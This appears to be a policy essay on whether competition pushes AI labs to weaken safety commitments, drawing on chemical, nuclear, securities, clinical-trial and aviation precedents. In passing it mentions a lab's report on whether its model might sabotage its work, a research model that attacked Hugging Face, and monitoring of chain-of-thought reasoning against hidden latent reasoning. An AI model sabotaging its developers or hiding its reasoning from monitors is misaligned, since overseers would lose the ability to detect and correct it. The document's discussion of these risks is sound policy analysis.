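Anthropic retreated furthest from its commitments, because it had promised the most. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, replacing a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready with two lists, which remain in the version that took effect on 8 July. The first list sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second contains its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

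The gap between the lists is widest for AI that could automate the work of AI researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system show that it would not significantly help a malicious insider, even the chief executive, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment and safeguards, and publish the results. These are serious measures, but a company could take all of them and still be unable to show that its chief executive couldn't use the system to help cause a catastrophe.

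Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model in some circumstances. According to the February text, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Neither promise covers the case where rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, or where Anthropic cannot tell. Those are the conditions where its collective action argument applies and where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most risk-taking.

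Anthropic lowered a standard because of what its rivals might do, before any of them had forced it to choose. It writes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but that it "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it."

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had damaged safety frameworks generally. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its old commitment. Defenders of Anthropic's change reply that the old commitment was never that absolute. In the discussion beneath *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about an earlier explanation of such policies, which said a developer would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. One reader thought it would be strange if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not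 also delaying." But the explanation also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

Anthropic's policy had long contained an escape clause, but a promise with an exception is still stronger than no promise. In April the company added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed training a model. But the policy did not require that delay, so outsiders could not have accused the company of breaking a promise if it had gone ahead.

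### What labs have begun to publish

Some labs published much more about how their models might go wrong while they were weakening promises to hold back. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic released a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had concluded that the model was not capable enough for its policy to require such a report. But it admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like", so it had promised a report on every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

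Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of the company's new Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also gave its staff more ways to report possible breaches of the policy. OpenAI discussed monitorability at length in Astra's system card, gave investigators access after the Hugging Face attack, and later let outsiders test the monitoring of its internal agents.

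The transparency index also found one improvement, in what companies disclose about protecting their models from theft. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would provide this protection. At the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing it. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures. Some did so for the first time because the researchers had asked.

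These disclosures suggest that competition doesn't simply push labs to say less about everything. A report on sabotage is embarrassing and takes skilled staff a long time to write, and no rival had forced Anthropic to produce one. But writing it slows a lab down much less than a pause would. A lab that wants to look responsible without falling behind has good reason to publish more and promise less, which is roughly what Anthropic did. The law also had some influence. The Future of Life Institute notes that five labs published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

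### How much of this is competition?

Companies often cite competition when they explain why they withhold information. Anthropic's entry in the 2025 index gives the same explanation for 27 of the 100 criteria: the information is proprietary, and secrecy protects "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google told the researchers that figures for training computation "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

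This is competition, but not necessarily a race to the bottom. A lab with a valuable secret would want to keep it even if every rival published everything, and the lab with the best secrets would lose the most from a rule that made all labs disclose theirs. Labs that withhold information for this reason probably would not prefer a higher common standard.

Labs also have reasons to disclose less that have little to do with rivals. A company that describes its training data may give evidence to people suing it for copyright infringement, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Published risk results could also help a customer who sues after an accident, while good scores on ability tests help sell the product. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and published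 the results at release.

Security is a weaker explanation for withholding information than companies suggest. Google argued that disclosing too much might help attackers corrupt its training data or reverse-engineer its models. But both Google and Anthropic described how they protect their models from theft, which might seem more sensitive than how much energy they used in training.

Competition does not always reduce disclosure. The four companies in the 2025 index that sell to businesses averaged 68 points, against about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers carry some of the risk when they build a product on a model, so they ask more questions, and a seller that answers them may win the contract. The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts this when buyers are attentive and care about what is disclosed. However, three of the four (IBM, Writer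 and AI21 Labs) are not competing to build the most capable model, so they may have less to lose by being open.

Testing time is the most likely place for a race to the bottom, because every extra week of testing delays a release. The *Financial Times* and Axios both describe companies hurrying to release models. But without dates for each model, the effect of competition is hard to separate from the effect of rising costs, and no lab has said publicly that it shortened its tests because another lab did.

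The evidence is much better for Anthropic's change of policy. The company weakened a promise, gave its rivals' expected behaviour as the reason, and published a stricter standard that it says the whole industry should follow. If its explanation is sincere, this meets all three conditions for a race to the bottom, though on safeguards and pauses rather than transparency. The explanation is also convenient for a company that wanted to keep growing. Political pressure seems a less likely reason. The rewrite came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but the company refused to give way in that dispute even though it was losing government business, and Axios notes that OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks within hours.

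Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, accepts that competition pushes labs to lower their standards but does not think this excuses them. He told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling broad regulation instead of pushing for laws that would make their voluntary commitments binding on everyone. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said.

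## What stopped such races in other industries, and what did not?

Tegmark's complaint assumes that binding rules would have stopped the labs from lowering their standards. Companies in other industries have faced similar pressure under voluntary codes, disclosure laws and licensing, and where researchers have measured the results, laws did not always do better than voluntary schemes.

### The chemical industry's code of conduct

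In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish one company from another. A company therefore got little credit for spending heavily on safety and could spend little without being noticed.

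In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, no outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

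King and Lenox tested the programme with government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

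The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, and members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look worse. It is therefore safest to conclude only that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme.

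King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. If every company signs the same code, the laggards are harder to spot.

The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by pushing companies to join. That pressure might also have made companies run their plants more carefully, in which case the estimate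 is too high.

Even the smaller estimate is a real benefit. Accidents may have responded to advice when pollution did not because an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its own production, so managers have good reason to copy a competitor's safety practice. Most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI labs might likewise share advice on protecting their customers more readily than advice on protecting everyone else.

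The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Andrew King had concluded that successful programmes often use third parties to check members, and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline them (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business). But certification alone seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents.

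The certifiers audited management systems, so a company could pass with well-run procedures for meeting a pollution target that was too weak. Similarly, an AI lab that set itself an easy threshold could pass an audit that checked only whether it had followed its own safety framework.

This research was possible because American law made members and non-members of Responsible Care report their emissions in the same form. AI has no comparable public record of monitorability or testing time, so if labs adopted a similar code today, nobody could tell ten years later whether it had worked.

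### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most American utilities then had regional monopolies, so they seldom competed for customers. But each could still save money on training and maintenance while relying on the others to avoid an accident that would turn the public against them all. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise their standards.

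The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, described INPO's inspections in 2011. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest were specialists borrowed from the plant's competitors or from utilities elsewhere. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more writing and reviewing their report.

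INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO's members faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. In *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO explains that its evaluations affect what members pay for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer receives the reports. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix its problems. It also makes sure that the NRC hears of any breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported itself. By 2000, according to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given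 the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC had ordered one of the plants to shut.

Reactor owners also share the cost of a serious accident. According to the trade magazine *Oil and Gas Investor*, they all contribute once damage to other people exceeds $300 million, up to a total of more than $10 billion. That is nearly $100 million for each of the 104 reactors in 2011.

Sharing costs does not by itself make companies more careful. A company with four of the 104 reactors would pay only about 4% of the shared sum after an accident at its own plant, which weakens its reason to spend on safety. But the owners of the other 100 reactors would pay the remaining 96%, so they have a strong reason to inspect that company's plants and demand improvements. Chemical companies shared a reputation in much the same way, but they had no inspectors to send and no penalty they were willing to use.

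American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO was founded. They ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO now puts the median for a related measure above 93%. These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained decades of experience. Every American utility had joined INPO, so there were none outside it to compare with. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers, who credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns. It also quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

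There is some evidence that the scheme's success did not depend on weak competition between utilities. About half of American reactors later passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai questioned this result in a replication study, and Hausman replied in a 2019 *Comment*. If she is right, competition did no harm because an unsafe reactor is usually also unprofitable. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. By contrast, an AI lab loses no revenue on the day it stops monitoring its research models.

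INPO also tells the public almost nothing. It shows a plant's results only to the utilities, the insurer and in some cases the regulator, because it believes staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. METR similarly worried about discouraging labs when it wrote up the Hugging Face incident. INPO's experience suggests that confidential inspections can achieve a lot, provided the people who see the results can punish bad results.

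It is not yet clear whether the voluntary model will work for a new generation of reactor companies. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. These start-ups, many of them from Silicon Valley, have more in common with AI labs than the old utilities do, because they are racing to get new technology working and have not yet seen what INPO could do for them. One told Camacho that it was "too early" to commit. TerraPower, an advanced reactor company, became a full member in July, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

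Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because Nieh considers the industry's safety culture so strong. The National Commission had warned against this sort of reasoning. Its report described a voluntary 2004 scheme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the scheme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

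### Making companies publish their accounts

Publishing sales and profits helps a company's investors, but it also helps its competitors and may expose managers who overpay themselves. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies to disclose detailed information when they registered new shares and, from 1934, required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish regular financial reports. Until Congress extended the reporting rules in 1964, they did not cover large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange.

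That year the economist George Stigler argued in the *Journal of Business* that the original rules had achieved very little. He compared new shares sold in the 1920s with new shares sold after the Second World War. In both periods, buyers had lost roughly a fifth relative to the market after a year. Stigler reasoned that the later buyers should have done better if the law had kept bad shares off the market. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that the later shares did do better over longer periods, and that his data contained mistakes.

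Comparing two periods so far apart is risky, because much more than the law had changed. The 1964 amendments allowed a better test, since they affected some companies and not others at the same time. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) compared over-the-counter companies with listed companies that were already under the rules. Between when the law was first proposed and when it took effect, the most affected companies had abnormal returns (gains beyond what a company's size, risk and similar traits would predict) of 11.5% to 22.1%.

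In their 2006 study, Greenstone and colleagues also reported a gain of about 3.5% in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply. In a shorter account for the magazine *Regulation*, they concluded that the benefits to shareholders greatly outweighed the cost of complying.

The theory of voluntary disclosure does not easily explain this result. If openness made a company worth over a tenth more, its managers could have published the same accounts without waiting for Congress. One explanation is that managers gained from secrecy even though shareholders lost. If the managers of a company worth $100 million had been quietly taking benefits worth $10 million, disclosure that stopped them would raise the value of the shares by 10%, although the company would produce no more than before. Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the gain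 came at insiders' expense. Investors may also not have fully believed voluntary accounts, because a company could stop publishing them or change its methods when the news was bad.

Managers who profit from secrecy would not choose a common standard, so this was not a race to the bottom in the full sense. The law still benefited the people it protected, but they owned the companies, so its value to them could be measured from share prices. No traded security falls in price when an AI model becomes harder to monitor, so the public's benefit from disclosure would be much harder to measure. Accountants had also agreed on much of what counts as a sale or a profit, while AI researchers have not agreed on what counts as readable reasoning.

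### Registering clinical trials

Drug companies have a reason to publish the trials in which their drug works and withhold the others. If one company reports every failure and a rival does not, doctors may prescribe the rival's drug because its record looks cleaner. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding unfavourable studies of an antidepressant in children. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

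Registration makes such concealment easier to detect. The organisation running a trial enters it in a public database before recruiting any patients, and states what the trial will measure. If the results never appear, outsiders at least know that they are missing. A 1997 law had required American researchers to register some trials, but many did not.

In September 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that they would not publish unregistered trials. The rule covered new trials from July 2005 and gave trials already under way until mid-September to register. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the main American database, reported that it grew 73%, from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October.

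The editors had no legal power, but drug companies and academic researchers needed to publish in their journals. A trial in a famous journal helps to persuade doctors, and researchers' careers depend on such papers. The journals acted together to avoid a race of their own, since any one of them could have lost important papers by being stricter than the others.

Registration may have reduced selective reporting in published trials. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration began, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who had registered their planned measure could no longer search their data for a more flattering one and present it as the original plan. Other changes, such as better existing treatments to compare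 against, could explain part of the drop. Some researchers also depart from their registered plans. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that 31% of the properly registered trials they checked had different measures in the registry and the published paper.

Congress went further in 2007. It required the organisations responsible for many trials to post a summary of their results in the database, normally within a year of completing the trial, and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials and found that only 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all.

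The government could in theory have fined a sponsor $3.65 million for a trial that was a year late, but at the time of the study it had not fined anyone. Overdue trials were easy to find, since anybody could search the database for them, and DeVito's team ran a website that did so automatically. The size of the fine did not matter because the chance of receiving one was practically zero.

Competition does not explain most of the missing results either. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals, even though companies had more to gain from hiding a failure. Universities and hospitals employed fewer people to deal with regulators, so some of what looks like a race to the bottom may be neglect.

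Registration could also discourage AI labs from skipping tests they expect to go badly. If labs listed their planned safety tests before they finished training a model, readers of the system card could see which were missing. The plans would change more often than in medicine, because labs discover new abilities during training. The bigger difficulty is that labs can sell a model without publishing a paper about it, so they don't need journals the way drug companies do.

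### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known recent failure was in aviation, an industry with a powerful regulator. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and Boeing quickly decided instead to fit new engines to its 737, a 1960s design, which became the 737 MAX.

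Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive new training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each plane if regulators required simulator sessions. But the new aircraft's engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

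At first MCAS was a modest system for rare high-speed manoeuvres. During development Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. It could act on a reading from a single sensor, even a broken one. Many officials at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not know how powerful the system had become. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

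Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The FAA sent instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

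The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on the regulator's behalf. The FAA could never hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner itself. The National Commission's 2011 report had mentioned aviation's use of such representatives as an example of industry policing itself. But the representatives still worked for Boeing, and in a 2016 internal survey that a whistleblower gave to Congress, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure.

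The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had also kept important test results from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

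The US grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than it could have saved on simulator training. But the savings were certain and immediate, and the people under pressure to meet the schedule probably did not expect a crash. A large penalty after a disaster is a weak deterrent if nobody involved believes the disaster will happen.

The US Navy started a submarine safety programme after losing USS *Thresher* in 1963. According to the National Commission, managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group audits the work. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. By 2011, it had lost none that the programme had certified. The Navy is not racing a competitor to market, which must make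 the rule easier to keep.

Airbus does not seem to have hidden anything in response to the MAX, so the case shows what competition did to one company, not a decline across the industry. It is still a warning for AI, where regulators are in a weaker position. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners, knew what a safe one should look like and could ground the fleet within days. Governments know far less about frontier models than the labs do, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

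### Do rival governments race downward?

Even a well-designed law might fail if companies can move to a country or state without one. Cary feared this in Delaware's case, but researchers have struggled to show that its laws hurt investors. Robert Daines found in 2001 that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than others. Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that this advantage disappeared after 1996 and never applied to large companies in the 1990s. Neither result seems to show the harm Cary described or strongly supports Winter's view that competition improves the law.

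Environmental rules are a better comparison for AI, because most of the people they protect don't own the companies. In a 2007 paper, David Konisky studied how strictly American states enforced federal pollution laws. He found that states followed the states they competed with for investment towards stricter enforcement as well as laxer, which a simple race to the bottom would not predict.

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described an opposite pattern, which he named the California effect. Because of smog in Los Angeles, Congress allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. It later let other states adopt California's limits, and in 1990 it tightened the national limits in the same direction. Car makers could not ignore such a large market. Once they had paid to build cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose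 strict rules elsewhere and sometimes had reason to support them. Vogel found that German car makers, who already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported tighter limits in Europe than their French and Italian competitors did.

A strict local rule does not always spread in this way. Suppose a company sells a million cars a year, 100,000 of them in California, and a California rule adds $300 to the cost of each car that meets it. Applying the standard to every car would add $300 million a year. Applying it only to cars sold in California would add $30 million, plus the expense of producing two versions. The company will choose a single version only if that expense is more than $270 million a year. Strict rules spread most easily when the market is too big to abandon and making separate versions of the product is expensive.

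Frontier models seem to fit this description, because training a separate one for each market would be very expensive. A rule about how a lab trains its main model could therefore affect customers everywhere. Filters and other safeguards are easier to vary by country. Published documents spread even more easily than cars, since readers anywhere can see a system card that one government requires, though not a confidential report to a regulator.

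However, the California effect works through sales, so it would not necessarily reach a model that a lab uses only internally, such as the research model that attacked Hugging Face. A factory can escape rules about how it makes its goods by moving abroad, and a lab might similarly move its riskier research. Moving thousands of specialists and several data centres quickly would be hard, but a company could plan the move over years.

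A higher level of government can also stop the process. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for several of California's newest vehicle rules, including its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California and other states sued.

### What separated success from failure

The cases suggest four conditions that made an arrangement more likely to hold. Companies were harmed by one another's failures, needed a gatekeeper's approval, were checked by outsiders, and expected a real penalty if they fell short.

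| Arrangement | Shared cost of failure | Gatekeeper | Independent checking | Penalty in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Reputation | None | None required | No expulsions by 2000 | No faster cuts in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Reputation | None | Of management systems | Weak | No clear further gain |
| INPO | Reputation and legal liability | Regulator and insurer | Other utilities and the regulator | Higher premiums, suspension, shutdown | Much more reliable plants |
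| 1964 securities law | Small | Regulator | Auditors and the regulator | Legal action | Higher share values |
| Journals' trial registration rule | Small | Journals | Public database | No publication | 73% more trials in five months |
| Legal duty to report trial results | Small | None | Public database | No fines by 2020 | 41% on time |
| 737 MAX certification | Small | Regulator | Partly by Boeing's own staff | Huge, but only after the crashes | 346 deaths |

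Seven rows are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as scholars tend to study famous successes and failures. Comparisons within an industry are more informative because less else changes. The same drug companies and universities that rushed to register trials when journals required it were slow to report results when the law threatened fines of $10,000 a day, which nobody imposed. The journals' penalty, a lost publication, was smaller on paper than the fines but certain to be applied.

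A shared cost seems to matter mainly because it motivates companies to set up the other three. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities both feared that one company's disaster would ruin them all, so each industry created an organisation. Only the utilities' organisation had inspectors whom members had to admit and a regulator it could call on. The journals succeeded without a shared cost among drug companies because they controlled something that each company wanted for itself.

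The 737 MAX is the clearest evidence that requiring a regulator's approval is not enough. Boeing needed the FAA's approval for every aircraft, but the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what needed attention. King and Lenox argued that only "informed outsiders" could keep self-regulation honest. Boeing's representatives were informed, but they were insiders, and many of the FAA's own staff were not informed.

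Frontier labs already share a risk, since a disaster at one would probably hurt the rest. There are also fewer of them than there were nuclear utilities, which should make an agreement easier to reach and monitor. On the other three conditions, they are closer to the chemical industry of 1990. Outside testers work largely at the labs' invitation, and a lab that breaks a voluntary promise risks little beyond criticism. Insurers, cloud companies or large customers might act as gatekeepers, as the journals did, but they would all have to require the same evidence at the same time. Otherwise, labs would take their business to whichever required the least.

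## What can labs agree among themselves?

### The Seoul commitments

The broadest agreement among AI companies dates from May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more companies signed later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to explain which levels of risk it would find intolerable. It promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below those levels. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase the risk or give away too many commercial secrets.

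Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework by the Seoul summit. GovAI counted 12 companies with one in 2026, so unless it missed some, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not kept their simplest promise, which was to publish one. Several companies published theirs within days of the Paris deadline, months before any law required it, so the commitments were probably part of the reason they did.

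The promise to hold back a dangerous model has proved weaker, because each company sets its own limits and can rewrite its framework at any time. The four labs that later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause could do so without leaving the Seoul agreement. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, but critics can quote it, as British lawmakers did when they criticized Google for its late model card.

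### Norms for readable reasoning

The Seoul commitments do not mention the chain of thought. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, addressed it in January 2026 by recommending four norms:

1. Develop standard tests of monitorability and report the results in model cards "as appropriate".
2. "All else equal", do not train the chain of thought to look nice.
3. "All else equal", prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers can learn as much by inspecting a model's internal activity.
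4. Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and designs.

The forum adds that other considerations may override several of these recommendations, such as the possibility that grading a model's reasoning would make the model safer.

"All else equal" is a much bigger loophole. A lab adopts latent reasoning because it makes a model cheaper or more capable, so all else is not equal when the norm would matter. The forum gives the example of a lab that turns down a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much harder to read. It offers no guidance on a large gain that makes the reasoning somewhat harder to read, which would be more likely to tempt a lab. "As appropriate" also leaves a lab free to withhold a bad score.

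OpenAI, a member of the forum, released Astra seven months after the forum recommended these norms. Critics would struggle to prove a breach, because OpenAI can reply that Astra still has to write out long reasoning and that the forum never specified how much hidden computation is too much. OpenAI's conduct fits the norm on testing better, since it published Astra's monitorability results even though they showed a decline, but it had begun that work before the forum recommended it.

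### How the monitorability tax affects what labs can agree

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that labs may need more than norms, depending on how much they give up to keep their models' reasoning readable. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and argue that the choice depends on how this "monitorability tax" compares with the benefit to society.

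A simplified version of the two-lab game shows why. Suppose a lab that gives up readable reasoning saves *t*, the monitorability tax. Each time a lab does this, the added risk lowers each lab's payoff by 1 and the public's by 5.

| Tax (*t*) | What the labs want | What could preserve readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Each keeps it anyway | Norms and shared tests |
| 1 to 2 | Each gains by giving it up, but both prefer that neither does | An agreement they can check |
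| 2 to 7 | Both prefer that both give it up | A law |
| Above 7 | Both prefer that both give it up | A law could, but it would cost more than the harm it prevents |

Labs can solve the problem by themselves only when the tax is below 2. Above 2, an agreement would make both labs worse off, so they would not sign it, but the public would still benefit from readable reasoning until the tax reached 7. A national law might also fail if foreign labs avoided the tax and took the customers. Governments would then need an international agreement.

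Whatever the size of the tax, Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs publish monitorability results in their system cards, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers look for ways to control models that do not reason in words.

Delaney was less confident by the time the report came out. He had asked an informal group of technical researchers how much more efficient neuralese would make AI once it matched human abilities. Their median answer was ten times, though they disagreed enormously. He guessed that neuralese would probably win if the advantage was more than about three times. He also worried that an agreement might hold for a few years and then collapse. Labs would then rush to apply all their accumulated computing power to the designs they had been avoiding, and AI might suddenly become much more capable. He still thought it was worth trying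 to preserve readable reasoning, but no longer considered doing so a clear win.

The tenfold figure is a guess about a technology that no lab is known to have used in a frontier model. Looping has brought far smaller savings in small models, though it falls well short of neuralese. If the researchers are even roughly right, voluntary agreements are more useful as a temporary measure than as a permanent solution.

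### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a new American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, labs would voluntarily submit those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

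The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception. They would also check that labs follow good practice, including "generating human-readable output tokens to understand model reasoning". Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. He wanted the body working within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency that would have the power to block a release from the agency's first day.

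Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The law gives FINRA its power. A firm that buys and sells securities for the public generally has to belong, so expulsion can put it out of business. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the rules of such bodies bind their members with the force of law. A member that disputes a penalty can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, can also add or delete FINRA rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

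*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering something similar for AI, an independent regulator to vet models. Officials drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

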